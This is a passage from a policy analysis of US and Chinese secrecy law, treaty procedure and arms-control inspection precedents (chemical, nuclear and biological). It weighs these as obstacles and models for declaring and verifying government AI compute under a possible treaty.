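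On 22 January 1996, 15 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the Pentagon released figures on the US chemical weapons stockpile. The stockpile contained about 30,600 American tons (27,800 tonnes) of nerve and blister agents, not counting the separate components of newer "binary" weapons, which mix their ingredients in flight.

By then there was less reason for secrecy. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, and the United States had signed the convention in 1993, which would eventually require it to hand over a detailed inventory. The Army also needed state permits to build destruction plants, and people living near the depots wanted to know what was inside them.

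Moscow had received figures years earlier. Under a memorandum signed in Wyoming in 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their stockpiles that December, and the United States and Russia exchanged more detailed data in 1994. The American government thus gave its main military rival classified figures that it still kept from its own citizens. An AI treaty could also begin with a confidential exchange, with publication later, if at all.

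It is less clear what the Pentagon held back in 1996. It did not have to publish its munition designs or depot guard plans along with the tonnages, since officials can classify each of those separately. The precedent is also limited because the tonnages described weapons that the United States had decided to give up, whereas a chip count at an intelligence agency would describe a capability the agency was still using and probably expanding.

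### Limits on foreign visitors

A declaration is worth more if other countries can check it, and Congress has made that harder at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 prohibited the Energy Department from admitting citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to the laboratories' non-public areas. The ban took effect on 15 April 2025, and that December Congress moved it to the section of the U.S. Code titled *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

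The restriction covers Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as well as nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. It closes only the parts that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency in charge of nuclear weapons. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that Congress's explanatory statement allows the department to partition buildings that also host basic research. Partitioning might open a room of computers used for unclassified science, but it would not open the room that houses El Capitan.

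The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

- the visit is in the national security interests of the United States;
- the visitor will learn no classified information or Restricted Data;
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- a background check has found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

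The 30 days would be too long for an inspection on 48 hours' notice, unless the secretary certified a list of inspectors in advance. The requirement to protect classified information is a harder problem. If the president shared a classified chip count with the treaty body without declassifying it, a Chinese inspector who counted the chips in the hall would learn a classified fact, so the secretary could not truthfully make the certification. The president would have to declassify the count first, or the treaty body would have to send a different inspector.

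The easiest solution may be to send an inspector from another country. The ban would not cover a Brazilian inspector. If Brazil were on the department's separate list of sensitive countries, the inspector would need only a background check. But China might not trust a result that none of its own citizens had helped to produce.

The law also exempts visits for International Atomic Energy Agency inspections and visits by people taking part in information exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a legally binding agreement. An administration could argue that a treaty to stop the spread of dangerous AI counts as nonproliferation. The argument would be easier to make if the act implementing the treaty stated this. A political commitment would not qualify, because it is not legally binding.

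The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) bars the energy secretary from letting even nuclear inspectors inspect a weapons laboratory until the secretary certifies to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data.

Congress seems more likely to tighten these limits than to relax them. The Biden administration objected to the House's version of the visitor ban, arguing that the government already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). Congress passed a ban anyway, but rejected a proposal by Senator Marco Rubio to cover all 17 of the department's national laboratories. In June 2026, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee promoted a bill to limit access, citing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according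 to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). A ban at all 17 laboratories would cover Oak Ridge and Argonne, which have some of the government's largest computers for open research.

### What a president could declare alone

Under current law, a president could declare most government AI facilities without asking Congress.

| Rule | Effect on a declaration | Who can remove the obstacle |
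|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Forbids unauthorised release | The president |
| Protection of intelligence sources and methods | Forbids unauthorised release | The president or the director of national intelligence |
| National Security Agency Act | Prevents other laws from forcing the NSA to disclose | The president, for a voluntary declaration; Congress, for a compulsory one |
| Special access program law | Requires notice to Congress before public release | The Pentagon, after giving notice |
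| Atomic Energy Act | Forbids release of Restricted Data outside approved routes | The Energy and Defense Departments, to declassify; the president, to share data under a cooperation agreement that Congress can block |
| Ban on visitors to weapons laboratories | None, but it can delay or prevent checks by Chinese inspectors | The energy secretary, visitor by visitor; Congress, permanently |

Declaring the location, chip count and power supply of a military or intelligence data centre therefore depends mainly on whether the president is willing to release them. Agencies would resist and could slow the process by disputing each entry. But they could not lawfully refuse a clear presidential order merely because they had classified the information themselves.

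Congress could take that choice away from the president, as it did for some Defense and Energy Department sites in the 2006 act on IAEA inspections. That act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, also bars the government from giving the IAEA any information of "direct national security significance" about those departments' sites. An AI implementing act with the same provision would prohibit disclosures that are otherwise left to the president's judgement.

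Congress can also try to stop an exchange already under way. The House's version of the fiscal 2025 defence act would have prohibited notifications and data sharing with Russia under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). A president who declared secret data centres on his own authority could face a similar bill within months. Congress or a later president could stop the updates, but could not take back the addresses China had already received.

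## How would Chinese law treat the same declaration?

In China, secrecy law could cover almost every entry in an AI declaration, from the address of a military data centre to the number of chips a city government rents. A ministry or company that disclosed such facts without approval could break the law. But Party and military leaders have the power to approve a disclosure, and no court or opposition party can stop them.

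### What counts as a state secret

The main statute is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which dates from 1988 and took its current form on 1 May 2024. Officials must classify a matter if its leak "may harm" national security or interests in fields such as politics, the economy, defence and foreign affairs. The law lists seven categories, including the activities of the armed forces, science and technology, economic and social development, and a final category for anything else the national secrecy administration decides to add. A cluster run by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would plainly fit the military category, and a civilian ministry's data centre could fit the scientific or economic one.

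China's state secrets include matters it has promised a foreign party to keep confidential, and this category could help a treaty. If the United States gave China its declaration in confidence, a Chinese official who leaked it could face the same penalties as for leaking a Chinese secret. That would protect the declaration from newspapers and third countries, but not from Chinese intelligence analysts.

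The national secrecy administration, alone or with the relevant ministries, draws up detailed lists of secrets. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, draws up the lists for military matters. Officials publish the lists only "within the relevant scope", so a foreign government may be unable to find out whether chip counts are on one. Each agency's head, or someone the head chooses, approves individual classifications. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels (top secret, secret and confidential), and city governments at the lower two.

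When officials are unsure, they must treat the matter as secret. If no list clearly covers it, the State Council's implementing regulations of July 2024 require the agency to protect it immediately and refer it to the secrecy authorities within 10 working days. The authorities then have another 10 working days to decide. While agencies disagree about the level of secrecy, they must apply the highest one proposed. Under the American executive order, by contrast, officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt. A Chinese official asked for chip counts would therefore be safest refusing until a superior gave written approval.

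Chinese law, like American law, has a rule on compilations, so a national table of government chip counts could be secret even if the individual entries were not.

Information that is not a state secret may still be a "work secret" under Article 64 of the State Secrets Law if leaking it would have "certain adverse effects". Each central agency defines the work secrets in its own field and registers the list with the secrecy administration. The number of chips in a tax bureau's data centre could easily be a work secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly binds government staff, which would leave a cloud company freer to report the data centre. Work secrets should be a minor obstacle to a treaty, because the agencies that write the lists can also change them.

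The same rules could slow much smaller disclosures. According to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), the alert system that the two governments discussed in September 2026 would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. A Chinese agency might have to clear such an alert with the secrecy authorities while the incident was still going on.

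### Who may approve release abroad

Until 2024, the law required an agency to get approval from the responsible department of the State Council, China's cabinet, or of a provincial government before giving a state secret to foreigners, and to sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The revised Article 37 only tells agencies to follow "relevant state provisions", as the side-by-side texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) show. The 2024 regulations require a review, a confidentiality agreement and supervision of how the recipient protects the secret, but they do not name the approving body either.

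These requirements also apply to foreign organisations' offices inside China and to foreign employees who need secrets for their work, so a treaty body could not avoid them by opening an office in Beijing. It would need to sign a confidentiality agreement unless the treaty contained one that China accepted as sufficient.

China's rules on classified survey data show how approval can work. If the State Council or one of its departments has authorised a project with foreigners, the Ministry of Natural Resources decides whether they may have the data. If a provincial or lower government has authorised it, the provincial natural resources department decides. Either must consult the military first. The applicant has to show that the type, quantity and precision of the data match the purpose. A declaration that gave exact coordinates for sensitive sites might need this approval as well as the one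 for chip counts. Giving only the city would be easier, but would make the entry much harder to check by satellite.

The regulations also forbid anyone to take top-secret documents out of the country unless the state has provided otherwise. Beijing would have to make an exception for top-secret entries in the declaration, lower their classification, or let foreign officials read them at a secure site in China.

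Chinese leaders could still authorise a declaration without amending the secrecy law. The agency that classified a fact, or its superior, can declassify it early, and a fact that an agency decides to publish stops being secret when it is officially published. The law also places the secrecy system under Communist Party leadership. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, reads the law as giving a Party body the final say over what is secret and who may disclose it. If that body and the Central Military Commission approved a declaration, the officials who compiled it would have little reason to fear punishment.

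### Laws on data, espionage and military sites

Three other laws affect the companies and inspectors that a treaty would involve.

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Companies that break the rules on core data face fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The size and location of China's largest computing clusters could plausibly qualify. Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. An AI inspectorate would probably be neither, but a cautious company would still seek approval first. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* advises companies to comply with Chinese requirements before giving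 information to foreign regulators, and to keep data in China where possible.

A treaty could help because Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty alone would not remove the need for approval. The law also leaves state secrets to the secrecy law and military data to the Central Military Commission, so it would mainly affect commercial and leased sites.

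The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing foreigners with state secrets or any other documents or data that relate to national security and interests. An employee who handed over a data centre's customer list could fall under this definition even if the list was not marked secret. Under the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, but the sentence can be life or, in the gravest cases, death.

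But the offence depends on the disclosure being illegal. A treaty duty would not automatically protect the employee, but an order from the responsible authority probably would if it were issued under a domestic regulation that listed exactly what companies must report. Without such a regulation, Chinese staff might refuse to answer even an inspector's simplest questions.

The Military Facilities Protection Law, last revised in 2021, would affect inspections more than declarations. Its definition of a military facility includes military information infrastructure, which should cover a PLA data centre. If the site is a "military restricted zone", outsiders may not enter, photograph, measure or describe it unless a military authority approves. Entry to a "military administrative zone" also requires permission. The State Secrets Law also bars opening either kind of zone to outsiders without approval.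 A treaty duty would give the military a reason to approve a visit, but a civilian ministry could not rely on the treaty to admit inspectors without that approval.

Contractors face similar controls. Companies that do secret work must normally use Chinese citizens for it, and those that integrate classified computer systems need a security qualification. An agency that hires a cloud company for secret work must make it sign a confidentiality agreement. As in the United States, the company may know how many chips it has set aside for the armed forces but have no right to tell anyone.

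### How China joins and applies a treaty

The State Council conducts treaty negotiations. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, some treaties then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, including political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The committee has about 170 members and exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. An AI treaty with the United States would almost certainly need its approval. If a majority of all its members approve, China's president then ratifies the treaty. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself.

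The Standing Committee can attach reservations to a treaty. China has often used them to avoid having to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Where a treaty forbids reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, China can still publish a declaration of how it understands a clause. Such a declaration has less legal force than a reservation, but other members can learn from it which demands China is likely to resist.

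China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty prevails over a domestic statute. Some statutes do so for their own subject. For example, the Civil Procedure Law gives priority to a treaty unless China has made a reservation. The State Secrets Law has no such clause, so officials would be unwise to treat ratification alone as permission to disclose a secret. The safest solution would be for the Standing Committee to amend that law, or for the State Council and the Central Military Commission to issue rules authorising the declaration under Article 37.

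A newer law could give Beijing grounds to refuse. Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, requires the state to carry out its treaties, but not in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interests. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American president's power to refuse a chemical weapons inspection. It is broader in that it applies to every treaty, and it does not specify who decides when the harm is serious enough. Refusing under Article 31 could still put China in breach, because China has joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty.

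Chinese companies could do little to block a treaty. American owners can make inspectors wait for a judge's warrant, but Chinese police and prosecutors issue their own search warrants. Chinese courts are also barred from hearing lawsuits against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Alibaba or Huawei might lobby against inspections, but neither could expect a court to keep inspectors out.

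| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | A majority of the Standing Committee |
| Make companies report | An act of Congress | A State Council regulation may be enough |
| Release secret military figures | The president, for most of them | The Central Military Commission |
| Enter a private site if the owner refuses | A judge issues a warrant | The authorities can order the owner to comply |

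### China's chemical weapons record

China prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention much faster than the United States did. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, 16 months before the treaty took effect. Both countries joined on the same day, but by then China already had the power to collect data from its companies, while Congress had not yet passed the American implementing act.

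The Chinese regulations divide chemicals into four classes: those that can serve as weapons, their precursors, the main raw materials for making the weapons, and a wide range of other organic chemicals. Anyone who makes, trades or uses controlled chemicals must report the relevant data and what the chemicals are for to the authorities, and submit to official checks. The State Council could issue a similar regulation for AI chips.

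Hong Kong would need separate legislation because it has its own legal system. Its chemical weapons ordinance took effect only in 2004, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, seven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Hong Kong now sends its declarations to the OPCW through the central government. A similar delay under an AI treaty would make Hong Kong an obvious place to rent undeclared computing capacity.

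China had hosted 260 OPCW inspections by June 2011 and 467 by the end of 2016. Of the 39 inspections in 2016, 28 were at industrial plants in provinces from Jiangsu to Ningxia. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) ranks China first among OPCW members in both declared industrial facilities and inspections received. This is good evidence that Chinese ministries can collect data from thousands of companies and get foreign inspectors into ordinary factories.

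The other 11 inspections in 2016 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says such weapons have been found in more than 120 places. They accounted for 107 of the 467 inspections. China has good reason to welcome these inspections because Japan must pay for destroying the weapons, so they provide little evidence about how China would receive inspectors looking for its own secrets.

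China has also declared some military sites. It is one of 14 states that have reported a former chemical weapons production facility, and it told the OPCW that it had destroyed all such facilities before it ratified the treaty, according to CGTN's *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Each year it declares the small quantities of the most dangerous chemicals that its Chemical Defence Institute makes. The institute, a military body that researches protection against chemical attack, is the most useful precedent in this record because it is military and still operating. But the treaty expressly allows such laboratories and limits their output to small quantities, so the declaration reveals little about China's military strength.

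The United States has doubted that China's chemical weapons declarations were complete. In 2001, the State Department concluded that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. By 2005, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, it claimed only that China could mobilise production. The United States never requested a challenge inspection to test either claim, so both remain neither confirmed nor refuted despite hundreds of routine visits.

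### China's objections to intrusive inspections

China has long accepted routine inspections more readily than challenge inspections. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that states must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons, and warned that such abuse would discourage countries from joining. China worried that a rival could make an accusation about chemicals to look inside a missile base.

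The worry had some basis, and American senators had a similar one about trade secrets. That worry would be stronger under an AI treaty, because a data centre may hold military plans and intercepted messages as well as models, and a challenge inspection could reveal which foreign chips the PLA had managed to buy.

China took a similar position on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It wanted inspections to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 51-member executive council, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be easier to approve. The negotiators settled on 30 votes. China also opposed letting states use their own intelligence to justify an inspection, because that would favour countries with the best satellites and spies. China signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and the treaty has never taken effect.

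Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. If China insisted on the nuclear rule for AI instead, a state that suspected a hidden Chinese data centre would have to persuade most of the council to approve an inspection, probably by showing members secret intelligence.

China accepts nuclear inspectors at some civilian sites. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how AI treaties might fail in China, points out that the IAEA works there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies and suggests the arrangement as a model. However, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer the IAEA and can leave out its military ones. Copying that arrangement for AI would exclude the sites that most worry Washington.

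### Would it be easier for China to comply?

On the law alone, China could put an AI treaty into effect much faster than the United States. It could write the reporting rules during negotiations and ratify within weeks of signing. No minority of legislators could hold up the process, and no company could challenge it in court.

China's military record, however, suggests a reluctance to disclose. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, whereas the United States has released its own total several times. China's 2025 arms control white paper revealed little about why it is expanding that arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought greater openness had never been likely. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with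 the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

China also used to report its civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA voluntarily, but it stopped after the report for 2016. No change in Chinese law prevented further reports. The leadership no longer wanted to make them, at a time when it was building new plants that could separate more plutonium. An AI declaration that depended on the same leaders' goodwill could end in the same way.

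China also has a strategic reason for the secrecy. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China had relied on keeping its rivals unsure whether they could destroy all its nuclear weapons in a first strike. A country with fewer weapons gains more from that uncertainty than one with thousands. The argument also applies to AI compute, where American export controls have left China with fewer advanced chips. An honest declaration could reveal how well those controls were working and which restricted chips had reached government agencies. Beijing might therefore want relief from the controls before declaring anything.

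That demand would meet resistance. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued that Washington should walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls. He thought binding, enforceable agreements were probably impossible for now and proposed that each country improve its own safety practices while exchanging information. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing has often been deceptive in arms control and would use talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

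Even if China's leaders wanted to declare government AI facilities, they would have to get a divided bureaucracy to cooperate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in frontier AI, as well as emerging technical networks, and finds none with clear authority to evaluate its risks. A declaration would face the same problem, because the Foreign Ministry could negotiate it and the industry ministry could question companies, but neither can give orders to the PLA, which answers to the Central Military Commission. Xi leads both the Party and the commission, so an instruction from him could secure their cooperation. Without one, the military could leave its section of the declaration blank.

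The absence of lawsuits and hostile legislators also makes a false declaration easier to maintain in China than in the United States. The leaders who would approve the declaration control the newspapers and courts, and an engineer who reported a hidden site to the treaty body would risk a long prison sentence. China's legal system would make it easier to start complying, but other states would have less reason to trust the declaration without checking it.

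### What Chinese scholars say about verification

Chinese scholars have been more open to verification than the military record suggests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is a joint work whose 12 authors include Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong. It argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Governments would first have to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The paper discusses three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

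A declared chip count is a concrete claim in this sense, unlike a promise to use AI responsibly. But the paper is cautious about how soon any of this could work. It calls for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry, before the two countries can identify arrangements that both would accept. In China, those authorities would have to include the Central Military Commission if the arrangements covered military sites.

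Lu also contributed to a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In it, Xiao Qian presents AI safety as an area where cooperation with the United States still matters, while Qi Haotian describes military AI as a mixture of cooperation and competition. Such scholars can test ideas with Americans before either government commits, and officials may listen to them. But they cannot authorise the release of a state secret, and the secrecy law applies to them too, so they cannot give American colleagues even an approximate figure for the PLA's chips unless the government has already published one.

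## How can a treaty check a secret site without exposing its secrets?

A government may be willing to prove how many chips a military data centre holds, but not to show what the chips compute. Arms control treaties deal with this problem through managed access, which lets inspectors in but limits what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access, and several governments have tested it in trial inspections.

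### Managed access

Before a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins, the inspected state gives the team a map of the site's buildings. It can also point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The team then writes an inspection plan, and the two sides negotiate how much the team may see in each place. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex lists measures the inspected state may take to protect sensitive information. Some would hinder an inspection of an AI data centre, because inspectors would need to check the computers themselves.

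| What the host may do | Effect at an AI data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Hides plans and project names without affecting a chip count |
| Cover equipment, including computers | Could hide the chips themselves, so an AI treaty would need to forbid covering them |
| Log off computers and turn off displays | Inspectors can still count chips but cannot learn what they compute |
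| Limit sample tests to whether listed chemicals are present | The nearest equivalent is an instrument that answers one agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit |
| Let inspectors choose a share of the rooms at random | Likely to find a large cluster, but not a small one |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Fewer people learn secrets, but other states must trust one person's account |

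The host must still offer other evidence about anything it covers or closes to inspectors. At a data centre, it might show them the electricity meter for a closed hall, since a hall that draws 50 kilowatts cannot be running thousands of H100s.

Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that work and may not keep irrelevant material. No citizen of the accusing state or the inspected state may join the team. If an AI treaty copied this nationality rule, China could request an inspection at Livermore without any Chinese inspector needing a waiver of the ban on visitors. China could still propose an observer, but the United States could refuse them.

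### Facility agreements and the confidentiality annex

The OPCW and the host can settle many of these questions in a facility agreement for sites that inspectors visit regularly. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires such an agreement to specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they may take samples and which instruments they may use. The host may not obstruct inspectors within those limits, even during a challenge inspection.

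A facility agreement would help with secrecy law because officials could decide in advance which facts to release. The Pentagon could rewrite a site's classification guide to match the agreement. China's Central Military Commission could approve a single list of facts to release, so officers would not have to decide during a visit, when refusing is the safest choice. But a state can negotiate such an agreement only for a site it has acknowledged, so a challenge inspection of an undeclared data centre would start without one.

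The confidentiality annex also controls what happens to information after the inspectors leave. A state can designate anything it provides as confidential. Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there.

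These rules give a declaration much less protection than an inspection report. OPCW staff can edit a report into a less sensitive form before other members see it, but the annex requires the organisation to routinely share each member's declarations with the others. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the treaty noted that this seems to apply even when a declaration contains confidential information. If an AI treaty copied the annex, the Chinese government would still receive American entries marked confidential.

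An AI treaty could instead let only the inspectorate read entries about military sites. Other members would then have to trust the inspectorate's word that the entries were complete and plausible. A leak would also be hard to remedy. Under the chemical weapons rules, for example, the OPCW is not liable when its staff disclose a secret.

### What trial inspections found

Britain tested managed access before the chemical weapons treaty existed. In 1990, its defence ministry finished a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government sites, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British negotiators, describes two of these inspections.

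One inspection took place at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers to inspect. Some of these contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited outside while staff covered the most revealing features. The inspectors could not confirm that the weapons had no chemical payload, because they did not yet have portable equipment to test for one.

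The other inspection was at a site that designed and made parts for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them. Inside those zones, staff covered only objects too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. Cooper wrote that the team, which included a nuclear scientist, still could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

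Inspectors would probably miss forbidden items that fit in one zone, so Cooper was too confident in thinking that their free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. Inspectors who choose 8 zones out of 40 at random have a 20 percent chance of picking any particular one. If the items fill 5 zones, the chance of finding some of them is 69 percent, and if they fill 10, it is 92 percent. Random selection would probably expose a training cluster that filled a quarter of a building, but it would probably miss two servers with 16 H100s in total, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

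British officials also learned how a host can make inspectors more suspicious. In the early trials, inspectors had to argue for every step and sometimes gained access to a building that turned out to be empty. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that John Walker of the Foreign Office told a 2002 workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. But he warned that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. Both accounts come from the British government, which was hosting the inspections and wanted a treaty.

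American trials were less reassuring. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied several mock inspections and found that inspectors could easily learn classified information. In one experiment, a team collected samples only outside a rocket propellant plant, but laboratory analysis still revealed classified ingredients, according to Kathleen Bailey, a Livermore analyst who opposed the treaty. The Senate's later ban on analysing samples abroad reduces this danger but does not remove it. A data centre's power draw can leak information in a similar way by showing when a cluster is busy.

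In September 1990, a team carried out a trial inspection of a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana. One member, a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant, was assigned to collect as many trade secrets as he could. He worked out some proprietary details of the production process from the equipment and records. Officials called the test unrealistic because he spied for two and a half days with no other duties and less supervision than his teammates. Closer supervision would have made his task harder, but a real spy would have been trained for it.

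The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that challenge inspections would probably expose some classified or business information, at least through monitoring from the site's edge. The executive branch was more confident, but it told the committee that access to parts of certain American facilities would be unacceptable. Good preparation also took a lot of work, and by 1994 the Pentagon's inspection agency had spent nearly 5,000 working days on at least 118 exercises and mock inspections for this one treaty.

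Britain and Norway later tested an inspection in which the host put security first. In December 2010, Norwegian experts played inspectors at a mock weapons laboratory that the British had set up in a low-security building at one of their nuclear weapons sites. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the hosts refused to provide maps or allow satellite positioning. They limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, and the inspectors had not realised that this included the time needed to change into protective clothing. The hosts also checked the inspectors' notes before releasing copies.

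The inspectors saw the container they had come to examine. The two sides also partly resolved a disagreement over the seals, which show whether anyone has opened the container. The hosts insisted on supplying all the equipment, so the inspectors chose two sets of seals at random. They took one set away and dismantled it, and the hosts applied the other. But both sides had lost sight of the seals at some points before that, so neither could be certain that nobody had switched them.

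In March 2023 a team practised checking that a Swiss military site held no nuclear weapons. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged the approach viable. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so the hosts had much less to protect than a nuclear state would. The exercise did not test whether inspectors could check what a computer was doing without learning secret information.

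### Why the United States rejected biological inspections

In 2001 the United States decided that another inspection system, proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention, would put too many secrets at risk for too little benefit. The 1972 convention bans germ weapons but has no verification measures. Negotiators had been working since 1995 on a protocol that would add declarations, site visits and challenge investigations. The draft had reached 210 pages, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*.

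On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol or endorse further talks, and the negotiations collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *Arms Control Today*. His two main reasons, given in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), were that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and that it would endanger national security and confidential business information. The government also wanted to protect its defences against biological weapons and its export controls, according to Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*.

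Mahley's two reasons reinforce each other. A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine can use much of the same equipment as one making anthrax weapons, and a weapons programme can fit in a small building. Inspectors could therefore learn a lot about a country's defences and still not know whether it was cheating.

Supporters replied that even if the protocol missed some violators, it could deter governments by making them less confident that they could hide a weapons programme. James Leonard, a former American arms control ambassador, conceded to the House subcommittee that heard Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), that the draft was flawed, but he thought it would improve American security. Pearson, Dando and Sims pointed out in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the text as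 the basis for a decision. That support shows that many governments accepted the risk to their own secrets, but it does not show that the inspections would have worked. The United States may not have been the only obstacle, since some states were withholding agreement until others met their demands.

Mahley's argument applies more strongly to checking what an AI cluster computes than to counting its chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and an inspector can count the chips without reading any code. But chips, like laboratory equipment, look the same whether they are put to a banned or a permitted use.

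### Designs for AI inspections

One way to protect military secrets is to keep AI chips away from them. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitored facilities, which a government could build outside its military bases and weapons laboratories. Inspectors would then not have to pass missiles or secret laboratories to reach the chips.

Housing the chips apart from secret sites would make it easier to admit inspectors. In China, a civilian ministry could admit them without military approval if the building was outside a military zone. In the United States, the energy secretary would not have to waive the visitor ban if the building was outside the closed parts of the weapons laboratories. But a chip count can be secret wherever the chips are, so someone would still have to approve its release. If the chips were moved into an American company's building, the company would also have the right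 to refuse entry. Intelligence agencies would probably resist moving their work out of buildings they already guard.

Another approach relies on inspectors because much of the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, which could start immediately. Chips could eventually report their approximate location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but they would first need better protection against tampering. Ansari (2026) cites an estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

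Physical inspection protects the content of the work, since nobody has to read code or examine a model, but it does little about the other legal obstacles. Inspectors need permission to enter, cameras in a military hall need approval from the secrecy authorities, and a private American owner can refuse both entry and cameras. The chemical weapons act requires a warrant to have an end date, and such a warrant could not authorise permanent cameras.

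Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to limit what a cluster can do without looking at its code. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for training a large model across several groups. Inspectors would check the cables and switches. The method would suit a military data centre that only runs trained models, but not El Capitan, because nuclear weapons simulations also need fast connections among thousands of chips.

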